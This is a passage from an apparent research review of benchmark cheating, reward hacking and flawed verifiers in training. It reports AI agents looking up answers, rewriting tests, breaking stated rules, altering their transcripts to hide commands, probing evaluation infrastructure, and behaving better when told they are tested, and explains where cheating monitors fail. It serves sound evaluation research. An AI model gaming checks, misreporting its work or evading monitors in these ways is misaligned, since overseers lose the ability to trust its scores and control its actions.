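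Finally, the detection rules differed. CAISI counted a run as cheating only if the cheating led directly to the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the model had searched for the task or the competition by name, even if it found nothing useful and solved the puzzle itself. No study has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

A third audit's result falls between the other two. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 464 successful Cybench runs and found cheating in 16 (3.4%), by four models. They counted a run as cheating if the model looked up a published solution or overwrote the tests. Dreadnode also calculated its rate as a share of successful runs, so the tenfold difference between 3.4% and Dreadnode's 37.1% must come from the models, the tools and the rules for counting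 cheating.

### What instructions against cheating achieved

In the second of its three conditions, Dreadnode gave the models a standard instruction to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the flag or the solution. In the third, it used a severe version of the instruction, warning the models that the evaluators were monitoring the run, listing the forbidden actions and threatening automatic failure.

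| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes with cheating | Score, all passes | Score without cheated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The last column matters most for correcting a score, because it shows that forbidding cheating raised the number of honest solutions. The models must therefore have been able to solve many of the tasks on which they had cheated. The clearest case is GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks without instructions, only 2 of them honestly, and 11 under the standard instruction, 9 of them honestly. The paper's claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times comes from the run without instructions.

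If 34% to 36% is a fair estimate of what the models could score without cheating, the original 41.5% was 5 to 7 points too high. Removing the cheated passes suggests an error of 15 points. METR's standard method makes the same kind of correction, so it may also overcorrect.

The choice of instructions can even reverse a comparison between versions of a model. Here are the results for three successive versions of Claude Opus on the 23 tasks:

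| Model | Passes, no instructions | Honest passes, no instructions | Honest passes, standard | Honest passes, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

The three generations of models appear unchanged by raw score, but by honest passes they appear to get steadily worse in the first condition and steadily better in the second. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks through chance alone. The swing from 8 to 20 is too large for chance to explain. A reader who had only one of these columns could confidently draw the wrong conclusion about the models.

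Instructions also changed how models cheated. Under the severe version, the number of runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which a model searched its own environment for the flag or the scoring files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models searched their environments this way for the first time. In seven runs, a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Eight models still earned at least one pass by cheating.

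Other researchers have found both larger and smaller effects. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. On these tasks, stricter wording cut cheating from over 85% to as little as 1%. An instruction takes little effort to add and is clearly worth including, but its effect on a new model is hard to predict, so evaluators who rely on one still need to read the transcripts or block the shortcut.

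### When the developer supplies the answers

The people who submit a system to a public leaderboard usually run the evaluation themselves, so cheating can come from them as well as from the model. Stein and colleagues built Meerkat, an auditing tool that can find patterns across many transcripts. It groups similar transcripts, then an AI agent compares transcripts within and across groups and looks for sets that together reveal a violation.

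They applied it to 364 transcripts from ForgeCode, the system that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026 with 81.8%. ForgeCode's software gave the model a file of notes called AGENTS.md. For one task, the file included the name the task expected and a note that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong one. The model copied the expected name into its answer, then checked the answer against the same file as verification.

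Stein and colleagues replaced every ForgeCode result that referred to the file with the result of the next-best system built on the same model. This lowered ForgeCode's score to 71.7% and its rank from first to 14th. The ten-point drop may exaggerate the effect, since the files clearly contained the exact answers on only two tasks. Even a much smaller correction could have lowered ForgeCode's rank by several places, because many systems scored within ten points of each other.

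The Terminal-Bench team describes the case somewhat differently, saying that ForgeCode's agent had itself downloaded solutions from the internet and put them in the file. The team changed those runs' scores to zero but left the entry up. It removed two other submitters' entries entirely. OpenBlock had hidden encrypted solutions in its program, and QuantFlow had uploaded the tests with its agent, which the company says was an accident.

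Submitters must now provide a transcript for every passing run, and a judge model will check all of them. The new rules disqualify a run if the model reward hacked, and the whole entry if the submitter cheated. In all three cases, the score would have been wrong even if the verifier had been sound.

Meerkat also found a false positive on BountyBench, a benchmark in which agents exploit flaws in real software. One agent lacked a package needed to run the vulnerable program, so it wrote its own short program to produce the file that the verifier checked for. The verifier also checked that a vulnerable line was still present in the original code, and this check passed even though the agent had never run that code.

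### Rates for newer models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a flag in a simulated network without leaving the permitted scope. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend between capability and cheating when comparing models from the same developer. AISI attributes the differences in cheating largely to the details of training. Kouremetis and colleagues also found no systematic relationship with capability. Rogero's (2026) survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls the evidence on capability mixed but finds that stronger models cheat in more sophisticated ways. If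 so, cheating could become harder to detect even if its rate stays constant.

In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Impossible tasks also contributed to a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the verifier worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to make the verifier accept their submissions anyway.

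Rogero also suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro also encourage models to look for another way to pass.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

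| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates do not translate into inflated benchmark scores. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was a bad way to finish the job, but it is a different fault from finding a hidden answer key.

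Rates of reward hacking also vary a great deal between sets of tasks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, METR's 2025 tests found it in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and over 30% on research engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, which is still in development. A low rate on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model earned its score on another without reward hacking.

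### How reliable the monitors are

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand would take too long, so all these audits used language models to find suspicious runs. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models each receive the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. They rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and a run counts as a detection if the average is at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case CAISI reported. This removes false alarms but can't recover cases the models missed, so CAISI calls its rates lower bounds.

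Cheating is especially easy to miss in long transcripts. Dreadnode's judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked well on short transcripts but overlooked cheating deep inside those with more than 100 messages. The average transcript in the study had about 111. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore added a program that searched for suspicious text, such as the name of a competition in a web query. The judge rechecked cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. The researchers did not measure the judge's accuracy separately for this task.

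The text search had the opposite weakness, because it could flag honest runs. A command that reads a flag file is cheating if the agent runs it in its own environment, but the correct solution if it is part of an attack on the target server. Without a check for false alarms, a detected rate isn't even a lower bound on the true rate. If 1% of runs involve cheating and a monitor catches 80% of them but also flags 2% of honest runs, it will flag about 2.8% of all runs, nearly three times the true rate.

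People can misjudge flagged runs too. When peralice skimmed the few runs in which a judge had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the model's explanations sounded so reasonable that the judge seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers the model claimed to have used were slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered.

Asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace monitoring it. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable, because they often cheated without discussing it. Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. Models sometimes went ahead even after considering whether an action was allowed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*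 describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then carrying them out.

A model may tamper with the transcript. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrongly believed that the verifier would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. They developed a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another. Wijk and colleagues found such alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

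### When the detected rate falls

If human reviewers remove the false alarms, the detected rate of cheating is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases the monitor catches. If a monitor detects cheating in 8% of an old model's runs and 0.8% of a new one's, the new model may cheat a tenth as often. Or both models may cheat in 10% of runs, with the monitor catching 80% of the old model's cases and 8% of the new one's. In the second case, nearly all the new model's cheating would remain in its score.

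METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR could become more concerned, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models against their written reasoning, as such training would pressure them to conceal their intentions.

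Early evidence suggests that one model, Fable 5.2, cheats less when told that it is being tested. In a scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added one line to the prompt identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers just one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a model could earn its benchmark scores honestly and still exploit weak verifiers elsewhere, such as in training environments that it doesn't recognise as tests.

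Evaluators can estimate how much a monitor misses by testing it on transcripts in which the model is known to have cheated. AISI did this with cases that people had identified by hand, so its estimate may not hold for cheating methods that nobody has recognised yet. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because every pass is known to be cheating, however well the model conceals it. However, models may cheat more on these tasks than on ones they can solve.

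Even a perfect monitor for cheating would leave two kinds of error in a score. A model may remember a solution from its training data and write it down, and the transcript will look like that of a very capable model. A model can also make an honest mistake and pass because the tests are weak. The SymPy patch that switched off a check instead of repairing it could have come from such a run. The monitor should not flag a run like that, so only re-grading the answer would reveal the error.

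## Training experiments: scores that rise under a flawed verifier

The training inference assumes that a model improves because its rewards carry information about which answers are right. The simplest test is to train a model on rewards that carry no such information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They used GRPO to train several versions of the model, changing only what earned a reward, and tested each version on MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% on that benchmark before the GRPO training.

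| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding by coin toss and rewarding a wrong answer each raised the score by more than 20 points. The equation from Rad and colleagues predicts neither gain. A coin toss has a J of 0, which should produce no systematic change, and rewarding a wrong answer makes J negative, which should make the model worse. For this model on this benchmark, a gain is almost no evidence about the verifier, because every verifier produced one. The coin toss is a control, so only the 7.7 points by which true rewards beat it can be attributed to the information in the true rewards.

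Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models, including Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Other Qwen models also improved with some of the flawed rewards, but scores for the Llama and OLMo models usually stayed flat or fell. The OLMo models gained significantly only from true rewards, so a gain on OLMo would have been good evidence that the verifier was sound.

Random rewards also helped less on newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, rewarding answers by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose problems are more recent than any of the models, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points amounts to little more than one extra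 problem solved.

### Three explanations for the gains from random rewards

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified its habit of writing Python code as a possible source. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each group had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to the score, roughly half the gain.

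Much of this gain is possible without training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. But code doesn't explain the whole gain. When they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the box reward no longer raised scores, but rewarding wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

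In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues name clipping as the reason random rewards would favour code or any other behaviour. Clipping, a part of GRPO, limits how far an update can change each token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, these limits are 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so only the lower limit applies, and it keeps the token's probability from falling below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects roughly cancel. Random rewards would therefore reinforce outputs to which the model already assigns a high probability.

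When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, they saw no reliable gain in 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with the same model. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the raw training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is not decisive, because random rewards push in no consistent direction and largely cancel over many updates, whereas a small bias accumulates. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence, but they varied so much that neither group's result is conclusive.

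A different explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. On this account, random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

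Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. True rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced unstable runs with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. The comparison isn't quite even, because the true reward gave partial credit for close answers while the random reward was all or nothing. Partial credit was needed because the answers had so many decimals that the model almost never got one exactly right. The model also had less room to improve by choosing a better method on long decimal sums than it would on competition problems.

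*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account by identifying layers that shift the model from reasoning to recall. However, its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the tests are meant to show.

Chen and colleagues think the model's strength matters more. With random rewards and no clipping, a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. The run then became unstable, and accuracy dropped sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the benchmark, did not gain as much. When they trained on harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without improving, while a stronger 32-billion-parameter model made steady early gains.

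Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination does not account for the gains, which goes further than their evidence. They report that the improved Llama's base model and teacher both showed contamination on MATH-500, so this experiment can't separate strength from memory. Their mathematical model has a gap too. It measures how much of the signal favouring correct answers random rewards destroy, and the expected loss is

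correct answers × wrong answers / group size

On average, this is exactly the signal that a perfect verifier would have provided, for both strong and weak models. This account helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wording placed around each problem, substantially lowers the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only brings accuracy back to its level without the template. Shao and colleagues report that even meaningless filler text in the prompt can raise the initial score. In a critique that covers *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least outperform a better prompt, which requires no training.

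Memorisation and better use of existing habits seem the best-supported explanations for Qwen's gains on MATH-500, since the gains shrink on newer problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unsettled because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Which explanation is right matters less for judging a verifier, because under all of them the model gained from something it had before training, and the verifier supplied no information.

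### Rewards with random errors

A verifier that is often wrong can still supply information, and several experiments have measured how much error a model can tolerate in training. Gupta and Joshi cite one by Lv and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, so that a wrong answer earned 1 and a right one earned 0. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for training without errors. The loss of under 4 points is small given that the reversals leave a J of only 0.2.

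Memory of the benchmark may have helped here too. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete the remaining text for 21.2% of them. But when Lv and colleagues reversed half of the rewards, which leaves J at 0, the model didn't learn. It therefore needed some information from the verdicts, unlike Qwen2.5-Math, which improved even with random rewards.

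Other models were far more sensitive to reward errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards. This corresponds to a J of 0.4, at which the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the setup probably caused part of the loss.

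Training on noisy rewards can also lower a model's scores on other tasks, which a developer who checks only the trained task would miss. Gupta and Joshi report that after Llama-3.2-3B was trained on noisy mathematics rewards, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%.

How errors are distributed also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of a clean run, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that scattered errors affect more groups. With eight answers per group, a 10% error rate produces at least one wrong verdict in 57% of groups.

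J also doesn't distinguish between false negatives and false positives, which can affect training differently. Rad and colleagues compared verifiers with a J of 0.3, and the model ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Clean training reached 20.8%. The gap between the two is modest, but if it holds elsewhere, a developer choosing between verifiers with equal J should prefer the one that accepts fewer wrong answers.

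### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared the effects of random verifier errors with those of systematic ones, which depend on the answer itself. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was perfect except for errors they had added. The error-free version served as the oracle. At every training step, they recorded the average verifier reward, which the model was trained to raise, and the average oracle reward for the same answers, which is the model's true accuracy.

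The training problems were newly generated and the model saw each one only once, so memorised answers could not explain the results. The table gives accuracy on 500 further problems after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
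| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The "Certainly" row is a direct counterexample to the training inference. OLMo3-7B's accuracy on new problems, as measured by a perfect verifier, more than tripled even though the training verifier accepted any answer that contained one particular word. Comparison with clean training, which reached 93.5%, reveals the fault, but a developer without a better verifier can't make that comparison.

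The first row uses the same random sampling as training. With less randomness, the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3%, so much of its rise to 64.3% could have come from answering more consistently.

The two words had such different effects because they came with different habits. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of their answers and then mostly solved the problem correctly. Soon almost every answer earned a reward, whether right or wrong, so learning stopped, but nothing pushed the models to unlearn what they knew. With "python", the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. One of these models answered the sum above with about −33.05, when the right answer is 79.637. Training rewarded this behaviour whatever the result, until it had replaced step-by-step arithmetic.

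Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding answers only for containing "python". This improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, which were more accurate when they wrote code, but did little for the others. The effect of a flawed verifier can therefore depend on the model being trained.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute each answer's GRPO advantage from the oracle's verdicts, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger t:

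C(t) = average oracle advantage of the answers containing t

A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same problem. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers on OLMo, with a separate training run for each. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
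|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The top two phrases were about equally common at the start, so they gave the verifier similar initial error rates, yet one run levelled off at 68% and the other collapsed. Under "reason step by", the model kept repeating the instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was also linked to worse answers, but it was rare enough to disappear as the model learned to solve the problems, so it did no harm.

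Other tests confirm that a verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues modified the verifier that accepts answers close to the right value so that it accepted wrong answers only on one side, either too high or too low. This version made fewer mistakes at the start than the original but produced worse models, probably because it pushed them consistently in one direction. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false negative rate of nearly 100%, but it only delayed learning. Qwen got past it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repeated English words that confused the language detector.

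When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, because a correct answer always earned a reward. The harm also depended on the starting model. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the verifier that destroyed the base model did not harm this version.

Occasionally replacing the faulty verifier with the oracle helped in some cases. With the oracle at every tenth step, scores that would have plateaued mostly rose later instead. Preventing the "python" collapse required the oracle at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

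### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Errors in real test suites may be harder to exploit than planted ones. Gupta and Joshi describe Zhang's study of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a stricter suite rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those were wrong.

Training with the leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps of training. This is good evidence that weak tests don't inevitably corrupt a model. But a developer who watched only the training reward would have seen an improvement that was almost entirely false.

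The leaks were probably harmless because they had no common trigger. A model can't reuse a program's failure on an unusual input as a trick in other tasks, whereas a way to switch off the tests would work in every task.

### Hacking inherited from training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment with this kind of universal loophole. The model has to combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can write a correct expression, change the target to something it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Training rewards passing the test, while a separate check against the original problem records whether the answer is right.

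Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning them first, and only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the real task, even though the loophole was open to them throughout. The researchers then prepared those six by fine-tuning them on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, a common first stage of training. They kept the 15,599 examples that passed the same flawed test, so the filter couldn't remove the ones that had passed by cheating, which were about 1.2% of the set, or fewer than 200.

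After this preparation, two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, learned during reinforcement learning to cheat in 80 to 90% of their answers. In the final evaluation, they cheated in more than 96%. Their verifier reward rose while their true accuracy collapsed. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated, and two smaller models cheated in fewer than 20% of answers.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. A smaller model that had discovered cheating without examples always changed the target instead. An audit that looked only for altered test files would have missed the smaller model's cheating.

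Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had seen too few examples of cheating. They prepared three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5, 10 or 20% involved cheating. Higher shares generally led to earlier cheating. Llama3.2-3B, which had cheated only modestly before, reached a cheating rate of about 80% at all three shares. So a model's resistance in one training run may depend on data that the developer did not consider part of the verifier.

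The test was equally flawed in every run, but for most models the flaw caused visible harm only after fine-tuning. A developer who first trained a model without that fine-tuning and saw real improvement might have concluded that the test was good enough, then reused it on a model that had learned to defeat it.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner and colleagues titled their paper *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, and the random-error experiments give that claim considerable support. Perfect verifiers are rare and expensive, and if reversing the rewards in 15% of groups lowers scores by 2 points, the money needed to eliminate the last errors may be better spent elsewhere. The leaky MBPP tests suggest that some natural errors are equally tolerable.

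Zhu and Kang take the opposite view in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced correct answers in the key with mistakes the model tends to make. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. When given several attempts per problem, the trained models were less likely than the untrained one to find a right answer, which a benchmark that allows only one attempt would not reveal.

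In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower final accuracy when training time is limited or a KL penalty is used. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit, such as a wrong answer key, gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. False positives that the model can learn to produce lead to plateaus or collapse, as in the training run where a judge model came to approve near-empty answers.

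This explanation fits the evidence well, but it is easier to apply after training than before. Whether an error is exploitable depends on whether the model finds it, and developers usually learn that only after it has. Conditional advantage gives some warning, but calculating it requires an oracle and a list of suspected triggers, and a developer who knew the triggers could repair the verifier instead.

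A low error rate on ordinary answers doesn't show that a verifier is sound either. Huang and colleagues, cited in the survey, compared an answer matcher with a language model fine-tuned as a verifier. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training its reward diverged from the oracle's at about step 450, as the model being trained learned to exploit the verifier.

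### Small gains from better verifiers

A developer who sees little improvement from training can also be wrong to blame the verifier. xVerify, a language model trained to check answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based matcher Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another system, TinyV, uses a small language model to recheck answers that a matcher has rejected, and this added 2.6 to 2.8 points.

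The theory predicts such results if the matcher's errors are mostly false negatives, which slow training more than they lower final accuracy. A gain may also be small because the model was already close to its limit, or because the training problems were so easy or so hard that they didn't separate good answers from bad.

Larger differences in verifier accuracy do show up in the trained model's scores. In one study from the survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A failed training run is therefore a reason to inspect the verifier, but two verifiers can differ greatly in soundness even when the models trained with them score only a point or two apart.

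### Small models and heavy reliance on Qwen

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. This is a serious weakness because Qwen models gained from rewards that did nothing for Llama or OLMo, and Wu and colleagues found that several Qwen models had memorised parts of popular benchmarks. Some of the apparent tolerance for bad verifiers may be specific to Qwen. Several important results also each come from a single training run.

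Most of the models were small, rarely above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to the smallest models. Tolerance of verifier errors is harder to extrapolate, because a weak model may not exploit a loophole simply because it can't find it. A verifier that was safe for training a small model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

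The largest gap in the evidence concerns agents that work through long tasks with tools. Gupta and Joshi found only audits of verifiers for these agents, and no controlled training studies.

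## Held-out tasks and independent verifiers

A developer who doubts a gain can measure it again on new tasks or with a new verifier. These checks catch different faults.

| | Same verifier | Independent verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Gives the original score | Exposes wrong answers that the original verifier accepted |
| New tasks | Exposes memorised answers and overfitting to the old tasks | Exposes both faults, but not which one caused a difference |

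New tasks cannot reveal a trick that works on every task. If a judge model accepts a lone colon as an answer to this year's questions, it will probably accept one for next year's too. An independent verifier would catch the colon, but it would accept a memorised answer because that answer is correct.

Suppose a new system beats an old one by 20 points, and its developer runs both checks on both systems. The results suggest different explanations:

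| Gain on new tasks, same verifier | Gain on old tasks, independent verifier | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remains | Remains | Real improvement, unless the verifiers share an error or the harness leaks answers |
| Remains | Shrinks | False positives from a trick that works on many tasks |
| Shrinks | Remains | Memorised answers or overfitting |
| Shrinks | Shrinks | False positives tied to particular tasks, such as hard-coded outputs, or several faults at once |

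The exception for leaks matters in practice. IQuest-Coder-V1 could also have copied fixes on new tasks in the same harness, so its score would have passed both checks.

The old system also has to be tested on the new tasks, because they may be harder than the original ones. There must also be enough new tasks to detect a change in the gain. With 200 tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between two systems has a standard error of up to 5 points, so an apparent drop in the gain from 20 points to 15 could be sampling noise.

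### What fresh tasks have shown

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. For almost a decade, researchers chose models by their scores on the same test images, which could have favoured models that suited only those images. In 2019 a team built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, by following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. But gains on the old images came with even larger gains on the new ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

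Scale AI repeated the exercise for language models in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems written in the style of GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models scored only slightly lower. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation. Memorisation can inflate scores much more than this, as with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500.

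Rewriting old tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrites tests for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The benchmark expands, summarises, translates or restyles the test texts and ranks the models again. On English data, the new rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.555 with the old ones, which means that about 22% of model pairs swapped order. Repeated runs of the same rewriting agreed more closely than that, so chance was not the main cause. The swaps don't necessarily show overfitting either, since a model can drop in rank after a translation because it is weaker in the other language.

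Other evaluators keep their tasks private. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides some or all of its evaluation process. Secrecy keeps tasks out of training data, but it stops outsiders from re-grading the answers. Auditors could find the broken tests in SWE-bench Pro because those tasks were public.

### How reuse wears out a held-out set

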